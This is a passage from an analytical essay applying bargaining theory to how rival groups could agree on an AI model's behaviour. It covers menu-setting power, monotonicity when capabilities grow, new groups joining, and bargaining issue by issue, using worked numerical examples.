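In one of the later games, played by Qwen3-Next-80B, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first representative, who controlled the only offer, proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and all three groups got the fallback. Another available plan, worth 57, 47 and 50, would have given the first group more than the requested plan and the other two more than the fallback.

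The Nash rule would have selected the requested plan, whose product of gains is 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880. The product for the other plan that benefited everyone is 16 × 5 × 8 = 640. But if the arbitrator had ignored the fallback and multiplied the raw payoffs, the plan that the second representative rejected would have won, by 180,411 to 177,480.

The number of games that ended in a mutually beneficial agreement rose from 6 to 31 out of 60 when the proposer saw a count of the groups each plan would help. The two versions of each game were otherwise identical, with the same request and the same reminder that an offer needed three votes. In 26 games the groups reached such an agreement only with the count, and in one game only without it.

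The result is still poor despite the large improvement. About half the time, a proposer choosing at random would have offered a plan that benefited everyone. The representative who stood to lose asked for such a plan in all 60 games, so a proposer who put that request to the vote would have offered everyone a gain every time.

The games are a poor guide to human groups for reasons beyond their small size and fixed payoffs. The same model played all three roles, and each game ended after a single offer. Ali cites experiments with people in which a unanimity rule delayed agreement, but such delay can't occur in a game with one offer. The representatives also had no members to answer to and no way to change the fallback. Human negotiators often disagree about what will happen if they fail to agree, and they may exaggerate how easily they could accept that outcome.

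## Who decides which model policies are on the menu

A developer can influence a bargain by choosing the menu as well as the fallback, because the groups can only agree on model policies that somebody has put on the menu. Independence of irrelevant alternatives partly limits this power. Under a rule that satisfies this axiom, removing options can't change the outcome as long as the chosen one stays available. Adding a policy can change the outcome only to one that wasn't feasible before, either the new policy itself or a mixture that includes it.

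Arrow's condition of the same name concerns changes in people's preferences, not in the menu, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out. Suppose A has 60 per cent of the members and everybody votes by the Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second. X averages 1.2 points and Y averages 1, so X is ahead. If B's members now move Z from first place to second, Y rises to 1.4 and overtakes X, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This violates Arrow's condition, but Nash's axiom has no bearing on it because the menu is the same. (Confusingly, Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, use the name "Arrow axiom" for a version of Nash's axiom that allows ties, after a paper Arrow published in 1959.)

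### Three changes to the menu

| Menu | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | (6, 4) | (6.25, 3.75) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| A milder X′ replaces X | (6, 4) | (5.04, 4.32) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| The developer withholds Y | (5, 3) | (5, 3) | (3.75, 3.75) |
| X, Y, Z and a copy of any of them | (6, 4) | (6.25, 3.75) | (4.5, 4.5) |

In the second row, the developer replaces X with a model that answers from the user's viewpoint but adds the main objections. This policy, X′, is worth (7, 3), which the groups could already have reached by mixing X and Y. The new menu adds nothing and removes only the outcomes that A liked best. The old Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is still available as a mixture of Y and X′, but A's largest gain has dropped from 10 to 7, so the rule now uses Z in 16 per cent of cases. A loses 1.21 units and B gains 0.57. B would have a reason to argue that X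 is too risky to build, even though the groups would rarely have used it.

*Rational Bargaining* identifies a weaker form of the axiom that both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules satisfy. Under this form, removing options doesn't change the result if the chosen outcome is still available and every group's best outcome stays the same. So anyone who wants to influence the Kalai–Smorodinsky result by removing unchosen options has to remove some group's best outcome.

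Withholding Y hurts both groups under every rule, and no axiom prevents it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't apply, because Y was the chosen policy or an essential part of it. Efficiency only rules out outcomes that the groups could improve on using the policies on the menu. An agenda-setter can go further and offer a single policy worth (9, 1). The only alternative is then the present model, so both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select that policy.

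A bargaining group could also gain by controlling the menu. If B could reduce it to Z and a policy worth (4.5, 4.5), the Nash rule would select that policy and B would get 4.5 instead of 4. B would gain nothing by doing this under the egalitarian rule, because resource monotonicity implies that no group ever gains when options are removed. A developer with its own aims might still remove some.

Copying a policy has no effect on the bargaining solutions, because the feasible set stays the same, but it can change the result of a vote. In a vote for a single favourite, two near-identical versions of X could split A's 60 per cent evenly and let Z win with 40. Under the Borda count, adding a slightly worse copy of Y, which everybody ranks just below the original, gives Y 2 points and X 1.8, so Y wins instead of X. If reinforcement learning from human feedback behaves like a Borda count, near-copies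 among the answers that people compare could skew its results in the same way. Copies also affect a rule that adds up utilities after scaling them to give every group the same variance across the menu, because listing a policy twice changes the rule's exchange rate between groups.

### Aspirations against padding

*Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* notes that Luce and Raiffa's objection to the Nash rule, that it takes too little account of what each party could aspire to, is aimed at the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives in particular. Nakada and Nakamura quote a similar complaint from the economist William Thomson, who asked why a compromise should not move against a party when the removal of options is skewed against it. Nakamura (2025) writes in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* that the axiom stops a rule from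 reflecting such shifts in bargaining power.

On this view, it is right for A to lose when X′ replaces X. But this assumes that the menu is fixed, like the size of a cake, when people actually write the menu of model policies. If A's best option counts even when nobody would adopt it, A has an incentive to propose the most extreme policy it can get onto the menu. A version of X worth 12 to A and nothing to B would reduce B's payoff by about a third of a unit under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as an earlier example showed, but the Nash outcome would still be Y.

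The Nash rule's protection has a limit, however. If the extreme policy is worth 16 to A, the Nash solution uses it in a fifth of cases and moves from (6, 4) to (8, 3.2). This doesn't violate the axiom, since (8, 3.2) was not feasible before. When the groups can mix policies, adding one that A values highly enough can change the Nash solution, even if B would get nothing from that policy on its own.

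Scholars also disagree about whether the axiom concerns fairness. Mariotti considers it a plausible condition on one person's rational choices but not a compelling requirement for a fair arbitrator. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, read it as a form of solidarity, meaning that a change in the menu should not help one party and hurt another. If the old outcome was efficient and is still available, moving to any other efficient outcome must hurt somebody. Solidarity then requires the groups to keep the old outcome, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates this requirement when X′ replaces X.

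Some rules fall between the two positions. Rachmilevitch calls a rule at least as independent as Kalai–Smorodinsky if, after a removal like this one, its new outcome lies between its old outcome and the new Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Nakamura describes a family of rules that includes both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. Each rule in the family expresses each party's utility as a fraction of that party's best outcome, then scores every option by a weighted product of those fractions. Equal weights give the Nash rule. If the weights are chosen separately for each option to make its product as small as possible, the score equals the lowest fraction, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Within this family, only the Nash rule is completely unaffected by unchosen favourites.

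When interested parties help write the menu, the worry about padding seems to me stronger than the argument from aspirations. That argument has more force when an independent party or technical limits determine the menu.

### Options that nobody would choose

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose that adding or removing Pareto-dominated options should make no difference, a weaker requirement that is harder to reject. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules meet it if the fallback is fixed. In their grant-making example, the fallback depended on the menu, so adding an experiment on rats that nobody would have funded changed the Nash outcome from the disease project to cash transfers.

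The same experiment can also distort a sum of utilities by changing how each theory's values are rescaled. Suppose a grant-maker gives each theory equal weight and rescales each theory's values to run from 0 to 1 across the menu. Without the rat experiment, the disease project scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and cash transfers score 0 + 1 = 1. The experiment has a value of −50 under the theory that counts all sentient creatures, so adding it stretches that theory's range from 10 units to 70 and shrinks the rescaled differences between the serious applications. Cash transfers now score 1.86 and the disease project 1.83, so the decision flips, as it did under the Nash rule. Rescaling the theories to have equal variances produces the same reversal.

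In a dispute over AI, a group could exploit this. Suppose B nominates a policy that insults A's members, worth −30 to A and 0 to B. With ranges measured across the whole menu, Z scores 1.75, Y about 1.57 and X 1, so Z, B's favourite, replaces Y as the winner. B only has to list the insulting policy, whereas it had to threaten to use it when the groups bargained over threats. Measuring the ranges only among efficient options would prevent this.

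### Menus without mixtures

So far the groups could mix policies in any proportion. If they must choose exactly one, the feasible set is a few separate points, and some of the theory no longer works. Y is still the natural choice from the original menu because it has the highest product of gains, the highest minimum gain and the highest minimum fraction of the ideal. But Xu and Yoshihara note that the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules may be undefined on a finite menu if they require exact equality. In the example, only the present model gives the groups exactly equal gains or fractions.

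Ties are another problem. Suppose the menu consists of the present model and two policies, worth (6, 3) and (3, 6) to the two groups. Both policies have a product of 18. Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal utilities, which only the present model provides, but his efficiency axiom excludes the present model. Mariotti reports that no rule that always selects a single outcome can satisfy Nash's axioms when the feasible set may be non-convex and the groups can discard utility. If the rule may select several outcomes, suitably adapted axioms again select those with the largest product, even on finite menus.

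A developer that wants a rule to pick a single outcome has to give up some other property. Mariotti reports a result by Joseph Greenberg for groups that can discard utility but can't mix outcomes. If a rule always picks one outcome and satisfies independence, symmetry and weak efficiency, it must be the egalitarian rule, which compares the groups' utilities. Lin Zhou's 1997 theorem, which Xu and Yoshihara describe, drops symmetry instead. If every party must gain and the rule satisfies independence, along with scale invariance on convex sets, its choice always maximises some weighted Nash product.

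Xu and Yoshihara propose using the Kalai–Smorodinsky idea as a tie-breaker. Among options worth (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4) to the two parties, all with a product of 36, it selects (6, 6), because the party that gets the smaller fraction of its best outcome gets half under that option and only a third under the others.

Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, calculate the Nash solution as if mixtures were allowed and then move from it straight towards the fallback until they reach something feasible. They replace Nash's independence axiom with ethical monotonicity, which says that no party may gain when options are removed if mixtures of the remaining options still include the Nash solution of the original mixtures. Their rule always gives a single answer, and small changes to the feasible set never make that answer jump. However, the rule can be very wasteful.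 In an example from Xu and Yoshihara, the options are worth (1, 36), (36, 1) and (2, 18), and the rule recommends (2, 2), even though (2, 18) would give the second party 16 more units without taking anything from the first.

The other two rules fare better if the groups can discard utility. Conley and Wilkie (1991), in *The bargaining problem without convexity*, show that the standard theorem for the egalitarian rule then still holds, as does the one for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with a weaker efficiency axiom. These results are harder to preserve on a finite menu where nobody discards utility. Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, cover this case for a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule that selects the option with the highest minimum fraction.

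A Japanese version of their paper, *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化* (長久 and 田中, 2002), shows that the rule then loses the monotonicity that made it attractive. From options worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2), it selects (1, 2). Adding (1.5, 1.5) makes it select that option instead, so the second party drops from 2 to 1.5 even though the menu has grown and neither party's best outcome has changed. The paper therefore uses a new monotonicity axiom, based on the lowest utility each party gets among the options the rule selects. The resulting axioms conflict with efficiency. In the running example, a new policy worth (6, 5) would only tie with Y, since A gets 60 per cent of its ideal from both. Imai's refinement breaks the tie in favour of (6, 5), but it allows small changes in the options to cause large changes in the outcome.

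Forbidding mixtures has one advantage. A policy worth 16 to A and nothing to B has a Nash product of zero, so adding it to a finite menu cannot change the Nash outcome from Y.

### When mixing makes sense

*Rational Bargaining* uses Harsanyi's reasoning about lotteries to argue that an option that is best on a menu without mixtures should still be among the best when mixtures are added. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can violate this condition, but it always holds under the paper's alternative, which adds up the fraction of its best outcome that each party gets. If the menu contains only X, Z and their mixtures, this sum is the same for every option.

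The paper offers other explanations of why coin tosses seem fair. People may care about a public procedure, the arbitrator may need to break a tie, and a toss stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. It then sets bias aside by assuming that the arbitrator is impartial. A developer choosing among its customers' values can hardly ask them to assume that it is impartial, so a public lottery may be worth holding.

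Conley and Wilkie argue the opposite, using the example of two free people who toss a coin to decide which will be the other's slave. Both might prefer the gamble to staying free, and their prospects are equal before the toss. Afterwards, the loser has reason to back out, and nobody would call the result egalitarian. Bargainers end up with the outcome of a lottery rather than the lottery itself, so lotteries need binding contracts.

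Mixing policies across conversations avoids that kind of permanent loser. It suits behaviour whose value in one conversation doesn't depend on what the model does in others, such as its tone or whether it volunteers a counterargument. Other behaviour serves little purpose if the model is inconsistent. If a model refuses a dangerous request three times in four, a user who asks five times has about a 76 per cent chance of getting an answer. Assigning each user permanently to one policy would stop the repeated attempts, but users could still pass answers on. When a model helps decide who receives a benefit, people with identical cases can fairly object to random differences in treatment.

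Group B is in a similar position if it wants everyone to get the same picture of public opinion. Suppose Z is worth nothing to B unless every conversation uses it. The egalitarian outcome, which uses Y in three quarters of conversations and Z in the rest, then gives the groups (4.5, 3) instead of (4.5, 4.5), and both would do better with Y alone. Before a developer assumes that a mixture of two policies is worth the weighted average of their values, it should ask the groups how much they value the mixture itself.

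### Who writes the menu

In practice, the developer mostly decides which policies are available, often before anyone mentions a bargain. It chooses the base model and the training data, which limit how any later version can behave. It also drafts the candidate rules and decides which qualities to measure.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to build a small portfolio of models, once someone has chosen a list of reward functions for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. The method lays a grid over the possible weightings of these functions, trains a new model only where the existing ones may not score well enough, and then removes models that the rest make redundant. For any weighting, some model in the final portfolio comes close to the best achievable score. In their experiments, it generally came closer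 than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that such a portfolio could serve as a menu of presets.

The guarantee applies only to the qualities on the list, so if nobody wrote a reward function for candour about uncertainty, the menu may contain no candid model. The guarantee also suits users who each pick their own model better than groups that must share one. Suppose the two reward functions are A's and B's utilities, with no penalty for changing the model. For every weighting, either X or Z scores at least 79 per cent of the best possible total. A developer who tolerates a shortfall of 22 per cent could therefore drop Y as redundant, and the groups would lose their compromise. Even if the developer tolerates no shortfall, weighted sums can miss compromises. If Y were worth only (5, 2.9), X or Z would beat it under every weighting,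 yet it would be the obvious choice for groups that can't mix.

Language models are starting to do some of the drafting. Blair and Larson observe that letting people state opinions in their own words reduces the organisers' power, since participants no longer choose from a preset list. But a model that turns those opinions into options gains a similar power. When asked for a fair statement, it interprets "fair" and chooses which parts of people's opinions to emphasise in ways that remain opaque.

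### Opening up the menu

Open nomination is the most direct remedy. If the developer withholds Y, both groups gain by nominating it, and one nomination is enough. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, however, groups would also compete to nominate extreme favourites. The Nash rule weakens that incentive without removing it, and a ban on mixtures removes it for favourites that give the other side nothing. The developer would still have considerable control, because it could claim that a nominated policy is impossible to build or too expensive to test. Kim and colleagues note that human review and adversarial testing of each candidate can be costly. A limit on nominations is therefore reasonable, but each group should have its own quota, and the developer should have to publish its reasons for rejecting a nomination.

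Generating candidates automatically takes less work than nomination and can turn up compromises that neither group thought of, but fifty drafts from one model may all omit the same thing. Using several models reduces this risk, as does letting each group write the instructions for some of the drafts. Generation works best as a supplement to nomination, since a group can recognise that its view is missing even when a model can't detect the omission.

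An audit can check what both of these missed. Under the Nash rule it has a simple test. If the groups have settled on gains of (a*, b*) and can mix policies, an omitted policy worth (a, b) would have changed the outcome exactly when

a/a* + b/b* > 2

This condition holds when adding a small share of the omitted policy would bring a positive average percentage gain. If the developer withheld Y and the groups settled on (5, 3), the test gives 6/5 + 4/3 = 2.53, so the omission mattered. If it withheld X and they settled on Y, the test gives 10/6 + 0 = 1.67, so the omission did not matter. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the auditor must also check whether the omission lowered any group's best possible outcome.

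The test requires the groups' utilities for the omitted policy, which they may never have seen in use. It also requires a list of omitted policies. An auditor can get part of that list from the developer's records of candidates it trained and dropped, but those records won't include policies that nobody considered. For those, the auditor would need enough access to the base model to build alternatives.

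## May a group lose when AI becomes more capable?

Some model policies are missing from the menu because nobody can build them yet. When AI becomes more capable, the feasible set grows, and a developer that runs the bargain again may find that the outcome has moved against one of the groups. Suppose for now that the fallback stays where it was, at (0, 0), and consider two inventions, each added separately to the original menu. (Both letters stood for other policies in earlier examples.)

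- V argues from the user's viewpoint and then shows accurately where that viewpoint sits among the others. It is worth 9 to A and 3 to B.
- W is a brilliant advocate for whatever the user believes. It is worth 16 to A and nothing to B.

| Menu | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | (6, 4) | (6.25, 3.75) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| With V | (9, 3) | (6.43, 3.86) | (4.5, 4.5) |
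| With W | (8, 3.2) | (8.26, 3.10) | (4.5, 4.5) |

Under the Nash rule, B loses a quarter of its gain when V becomes available, because B's concessions are now more useful to A. Before V existed, any move beyond Y brought A one unit for each unit B gave up. Moving from Y to V brings A three units for each unit B gives up. A's gain rises by 50 per cent, and the product of the two gains rises from 24 to 27, so the rule selects V.

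Adding V leaves the ideal point at (10, 6), since X is still the best policy for A and Z the best for B. Individual monotonicity therefore requires that neither group lose, and the Nash rule violates it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a point further along the same line from the fallback to the ideal point. Under this rule, the groups use V in one case out of seven and Y in the rest, and each gets 64.3 per cent of its largest possible gain, up from 62.5.

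W raises A's ideal from 10 to 16, which tilts that line towards A. Individual monotonicity protects B only when A's ideal stays the same, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can leave B 0.65 units worse off without violating it. B then gets slightly less than under the Nash rule. With three or more groups, even the protection in case V disappears, as Roth's impossibility theorem showed.

The egalitarian outcome doesn't change in either case, because neither invention allows equal gains above 4.5. Kalai proved that, under some further conditions, only a rule that fixes the ratio of gains in advance can guarantee that no group ever loses when more outcomes become possible.

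Not all progress creates this problem. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) considers people with equal rights to a growing stock of goods. If two people divide a single good, neither loses under the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but with two or more goods somebody can lose. For the Nash rule, the one-good result can be explained by assuming that each person values extra units less and less. At the solution, a little more of the good would increase each person's gain by the same percentage, and that percentage shrinks as a person's share grows. If one person's share fell while the total rose, the two percentages would no longer match. So if better hardware only gives two groups more computing time to divide, neither loses under either rule. V and W are different because they change how much of one group's gain must be given up to increase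 the other's.

### Why no scale-invariant rule can promise that nobody loses

No efficient and symmetric rule can both ignore the units of utility, as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do, and guarantee that no group loses when AI becomes more capable. Two triangular sets of achievable utilities are enough to prove this, with the fallback at (0, 0) in both.

The first example is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Halving the first party's utilities makes the triangle symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency give each party 1/2. By scale invariance, we can undo the halving to get the outcome (1, 1/2) in the original units.

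The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) overlaps the first one in a four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). Exchanging the parties leaves this overlap unchanged, so any symmetric and efficient rule selects (2/3, 2/3).

Suppose the overlap is what the parties can achieve today, and new technology expands it into the first triangle. Every old option remains and the fallback is the same, yet the second party drops from 2/3 to 1/2, which violates resource monotonicity. If the overlap grew into the second triangle instead, the first party would lose.

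The conflict depends on all four assumptions. A rule that always selects the fallback satisfies all of them except efficiency. Kıbrıs points out that a dictatorial rule, which gives one party as much as possible while the others stay at their fallbacks, satisfies both scale invariance and resource monotonicity. In the triangles above, it violates only symmetry. The conflict therefore arises for anyone who wants to treat the parties alike without comparing their utilities.

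*Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* describes the conflict between scale invariance and resource monotonicity as well known. The proof doesn't establish which condition should be given up. Someone confident about comparing the groups' gains can give up scale invariance and adopt equal gains, while someone who thinks such comparisons are guesswork can conclude that resource monotonicity is too strong a requirement.

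### Whether B has a grievance

The moral case for B starts from solidarity. According to Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, everyone's welfare should move in the same direction when circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible. Better technology makes it possible for everyone to gain, so nobody should lose. If A's members paid for the research behind V, they may be responsible for the change. That would be a reason to give A more of the benefit, but it is hard to see why it would justify making B worse off than before.

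Monotonicity also matters for practical reasons. Samet and Kalai show that it is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation when self-interested parties control how much they cooperate. Under the Nash rule, B would be one unit better off if nobody ever built V. Refusing to agree once V exists would not help, because B would then get the fallback. B has to act earlier, by withholding the feedback that V's training needs or lobbying for a ban. It might also exaggerate V's dangers, which would give other people a reason to discount B's warnings even when they were true. A developer that wants honest advice about which capabilities are safe should worry about a rule that leaves some of its advisers worse off when AI becomes more capable.

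The egalitarian rule removes B's motive to obstruct V, but it also removes A's motive to help build it, because A gets 4.5 with or without it. A can also forgo very large gains under this rule. If W were worth 1,000 to A instead of 16, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both select (500, 3), while the egalitarian rule would give each group about 5.96. A would get about 494 less than under the other two rules so that B could get about 3 more.

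In the same example, B's losses have a limit. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules guarantee each of two parties at least half of its largest possible gain, so B gets at least 3 whatever is invented, as long as some policy worth 6 to B leaves A no worse off than the fallback.

Rachmilevitch (2019), in *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*, offers what is probably the best defence of the Nash rule here. With two parties, if a larger feasible set lowers the smaller of the two gains, it must raise their total, and if it lowers the total, it must raise the smaller gain. The reason is short. If the smaller gain is m and the total is s, the product is

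m(s − m)

which rises with s, and also with m as long as m is less than half of s. A larger menu can't reduce the highest available product, so m and s can't both fall.

In case V the smaller gain drops from 4 to 3 and the total rises from 10 to 12. If a unit for A matters only a tenth as much as a unit for B, the change from Y to V takes the groups from (0.6, 4) to (0.9, 3), so the total falls but the worse-off group gains. Because the Nash rule is scale invariant, B's loss always has some justification, either a higher total or a gain for the worse-off group, whatever the true exchange rate between the groups is.

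Rachmilevitch proves that the guarantee fails with three or more parties. Suppose the only alternative to the fallback is worth (1, 10, 1) to three groups, and then a new policy worth (0.9, 8, 2) becomes available. The Nash rule selects the new policy because the product rises from 10 to 14.4. But the smallest gain falls from 1 to 0.9 and the total falls from 12 to 10.9, so the change is worse by both egalitarian and utilitarian standards.

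### Compensation, and what counts as losing

If the groups can pay each other and value money at a constant rate, neither loses when AI becomes more capable. With utilities measured in money, all three rules divide the largest available total equally. Each group gets 5 from the original menu, 6 with V and 8 with W. B would therefore welcome an invention that directly benefits only A.

Without payments, any compensation has to come from the model's behaviour, and none is available in these two cases. Y is still efficient after either invention, so no outcome that gives B at least 4 gives A more than 6. A promise never to leave B below its level under Y would prevent the groups from using V or W at all.

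Such a promise in effect makes the earlier agreement the new fallback, so two developers serving identical groups with identical menus could reach different outcomes because one invented V before the first bargain and the other afterwards. B still gains 3 units from V, measured from the original fallback. It got 4 under the old menu only because nobody knew how to build something that A would value so highly, and it is not obvious that this luck gives B a lasting claim.

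B's claim is stronger if its members rely on the agreement, for example because they have designed school lessons around a model that sets out the range of views. But that is a better reason for advance notice and a gradual transition than for a permanent right to the old outcome. A developer can also reduce the grievance by announcing before the first bargain that it will bargain again as its technology improves, since neither group knows at that stage which of them the next invention will favour.

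Promising that nobody will lose can also conflict with guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare. Thomson reports a result about dividing several goods among people who may consider them poor substitutes for one another. If an efficient rule guarantees each person at least the welfare they would get from some fixed percentage of all the goods, however small, somebody can lose when the stock of goods grows. An efficient rule that never lets anyone lose must therefore sometimes leave a person with almost nothing.

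The result is about goods that people consume separately, while a shared AI model is closer to a public good, which everyone uses at once. Thomson reports a more encouraging theorem by Hervé Moulin for economies with one public good and one private good, such as money. It concerns a rule that leaves each person as well off as if they had an equal share of the money and received some amount of the public good for free, where this hypothetical amount is the same for everyone. Under certain conditions, this is the only efficient rule under which better technology never hurts anyone and each person is at least as well off as if they had paid for the public good by themselves out of an equal share of the money.

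This gives the egalitarian idea a concrete unit. If users of a model disagreed only about how much they would pay for quality, a developer could ask each of them how good a free model would have to be to match the deal they were offered. But the theorem fails with more than one public good, and groups A and B disagree about what makes a model better. A sees W as a large improvement and B sees it as no improvement, so they share no scale of quality that the developer could use to ask the question.

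### When capability also changes the fallback

Resource monotonicity protects a group only while the fallback stays the same. Suppose the research behind V also lets A run its own modest model, as in the earlier example, which moves the fallback to (4, 0). The Nash rule still selects (9, 3), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (8.2, 3.27). The egalitarian rule, which was supposed to protect B, now selects (7.5, 3.5), so B loses one unit.

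A group may lose because of the reasonable-sounding requirement that a party should not lose when its own fallback improves and nothing else changes. All three rules satisfy this requirement, and Bossert credits Thomson with results on them. Bossert also describes a stronger version, in which that party must be the only one to gain. When one group can gain only if the other loses, anything group A gains from a better fallback comes from group B.

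Capability that spreads evenly has the opposite effect. If each group could run its own model, worth 3 to that group, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both select (6, 4) even with V available. B would keep everything it had under the original Nash agreement. Cheap, capable models that small groups can run themselves may therefore do more for B than changing the bargaining rule would.

More capable AI can also make a failure to agree more dangerous. If rival systems built after a breakdown would leave B 6 units worse off and A unaffected, the fallback would be (0, −6). The egalitarian rule would then select V, because (9, 3) gives each group 9 units more than the fallback.

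### When new groups join

A more capable model attracts more users, and some of them will form groups that want a say in its values. Thomson's *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983) proposes an axiom for this case, population monotonicity. It requires everybody to contribute if making room for a newcomer takes sacrifices. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) explains the axiom as another form of solidarity. The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone's, and the axiom rules out outcomes in which some of the original parties lose by accommodating those claims while others gain.

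Suppose group C joins A and B when the menu is X, Y and Z. C values X at 5 and considers Y and Z no better than the present model.

| Rule | Before C joins (A, B) | After C joins (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 4) | (6.67, 2, 3.33) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.25, 3.75) | (5, 3, 2.5) |
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | (2.73, 2.73, 2.73) |

Under the Nash rule, A benefits from C's arrival because both like X, while B loses half of its gain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A and B each lose a fifth of their gains, and all three groups end up with half of their largest possible gains. Thomson proved in 1983 that this rule, extended to any number of parties, is the only one that satisfies population monotonicity together with efficiency, scale invariance, continuity and anonymity, a stronger form of symmetry. This result gives a second justification for the rule, which applies to large groups,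 where the original monotonicity argument fails.

The egalitarian rule also leaves both original groups with less, but only because it makes A throw away half of the 5.45 units it would get from the chosen mixture of X and Z. Leximin would let A keep all 5.45, so A would gain from C's arrival while B would still lose.

It is less clear that anyone should lose when newcomers join a shared AI model. In *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson notes that when an extra person brings benefits to others, as can happen with public goods, the natural requirement is that everyone already present gains. If C's subscriptions pay for research that produces a better compromise than Y, A and B could both gain. Population monotonicity in its original form fits the case where C brings only another opinion about how the model should behave.

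### A model that follows its training more sharply

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a related way in which changing a model can help some people and harm others. Their model chooses between pairs of options described by numerical features. Each person's preferences and the model's learned preferences are lists of weights on those features. The more an option's learned score exceeds the alternative's, the more often the model picks it. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person than a coin toss.

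Multiplying all of a model's learned preference weights by the same number makes it favour the same options more consistently. This helps people whose preferences tend to agree with the learned ones and harms people whose preferences tend to oppose them. Suppose that on one kind of question, group A's members prefer the first answer by 2 units, group B's members prefer the second by 1, and the model has learned a difference of 0.5 in favour of the first. It gives the first answer 62 per cent of the time. Multiplying the learned weights by four raises this to 88 per cent. Compared with a coin toss, A's average benefit rises from 0.24 to 0.76 units, while B's average loss grows from 0.12 to 0.38.

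Here the model responds more sharply to fixed preferences, which differs from becoming more capable in general. The scaled-up model cannot write a better answer than before, and the set of achievable outcomes is the same, so neither monotonicity axiom applies. B's complaint is also more basic than in cases V and W. If the coin toss is the fallback, B was already worse off than under the coin toss before the scaling, and a bargaining rule would have excluded both versions of the model.

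Wojtowicz and colleagues studied the same effect in data from 2,387 people who chose between language models' responses. They compared the policy that maximizes total utility, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a method that in effect answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Under all three, some people did worse than with a coin toss, and welfare became more unequal as the researchers made people's choices less noisy. In two other datasets, on allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, people differed more in how strongly they held their preferences than in what they preferred, so a more decisive model should harm fewer people there.

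The proposed remedy is to maximise total utility subject to a floor for each person. This has the same effect as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. In the data on language models, the floors removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of that drop came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet.

A developer could use such floors to limit what a group loses from progress without keeping the old agreement fixed. When V is available, maximising the total gives (9, 3). A floor of 3.5 for B changes this to (7.5, 3.5), and a floor of 4 brings the groups back to Y. A loses three units for each unit the floor saves B, so the groups would have to agree on how much protection is worth that loss before they know whose favourite option the next invention will improve.

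## One bargain over everything or a separate bargain on each issue

So far, groups A and B have bargained over complete model policies. A complete policy covers thousands of topics, so a developer might find it easier to settle them one at a time. But separate bargains can leave both groups much worse off, because neither can give way on a topic it hardly cares about in return for getting its way on one that matters a lot to it.

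Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with a woman torn equally between two moral theories. She must make two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. On each theory, one choice matters enormously and the other only slightly. Their numbers also fit a dispute about AI. Suppose A strongly wants the model to write campaign speeches and mildly wants it to write graphic violence in fiction, while B strongly objects to the violence and mildly dislikes the speeches.

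| What the model agrees to write | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and violent scenes | 10 | −10 |
| Speeches only | 9 | 9 |
| Violent scenes only | −9 | −9 |
| Neither | −10 | 10 |

Take each group's worst outcome as the fallback, which gives (−10, −10). "Speeches only" then brings each group a gain of 19 out of a possible 20. The gains are equal, the fractions are equal, and the product of 361 is the largest available, so all three bargaining rules select it. (They agree partly because the numbers are symmetric.)

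To bargain topic by topic, the groups need utilities for each topic. For speeches, the utilities of A and B are (9.5, −0.5) if the model writes them and (−9.5, 0.5) if it refuses. For violent scenes, they are (0.5, −9.5) if it writes them and (−0.5, 9.5) if it refuses. Adding the utilities across the two topics gives the numbers in the table. If the model writes a share p of the requested speeches, A gains 19p over its worst outcome on that topic and B gains 1 − p over its own.

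- The Nash rule maximises 19p(1 − p), which gives p = 1/2.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule equalises the fractions p and 1 − p, which also gives p = 1/2.
- The egalitarian rule sets 19p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/20.

Violent scenes are the mirror image, with the groups' roles exchanged.

| Rule | Joint bargain | Speeches alone | Violent scenes alone | Total of separate bargains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
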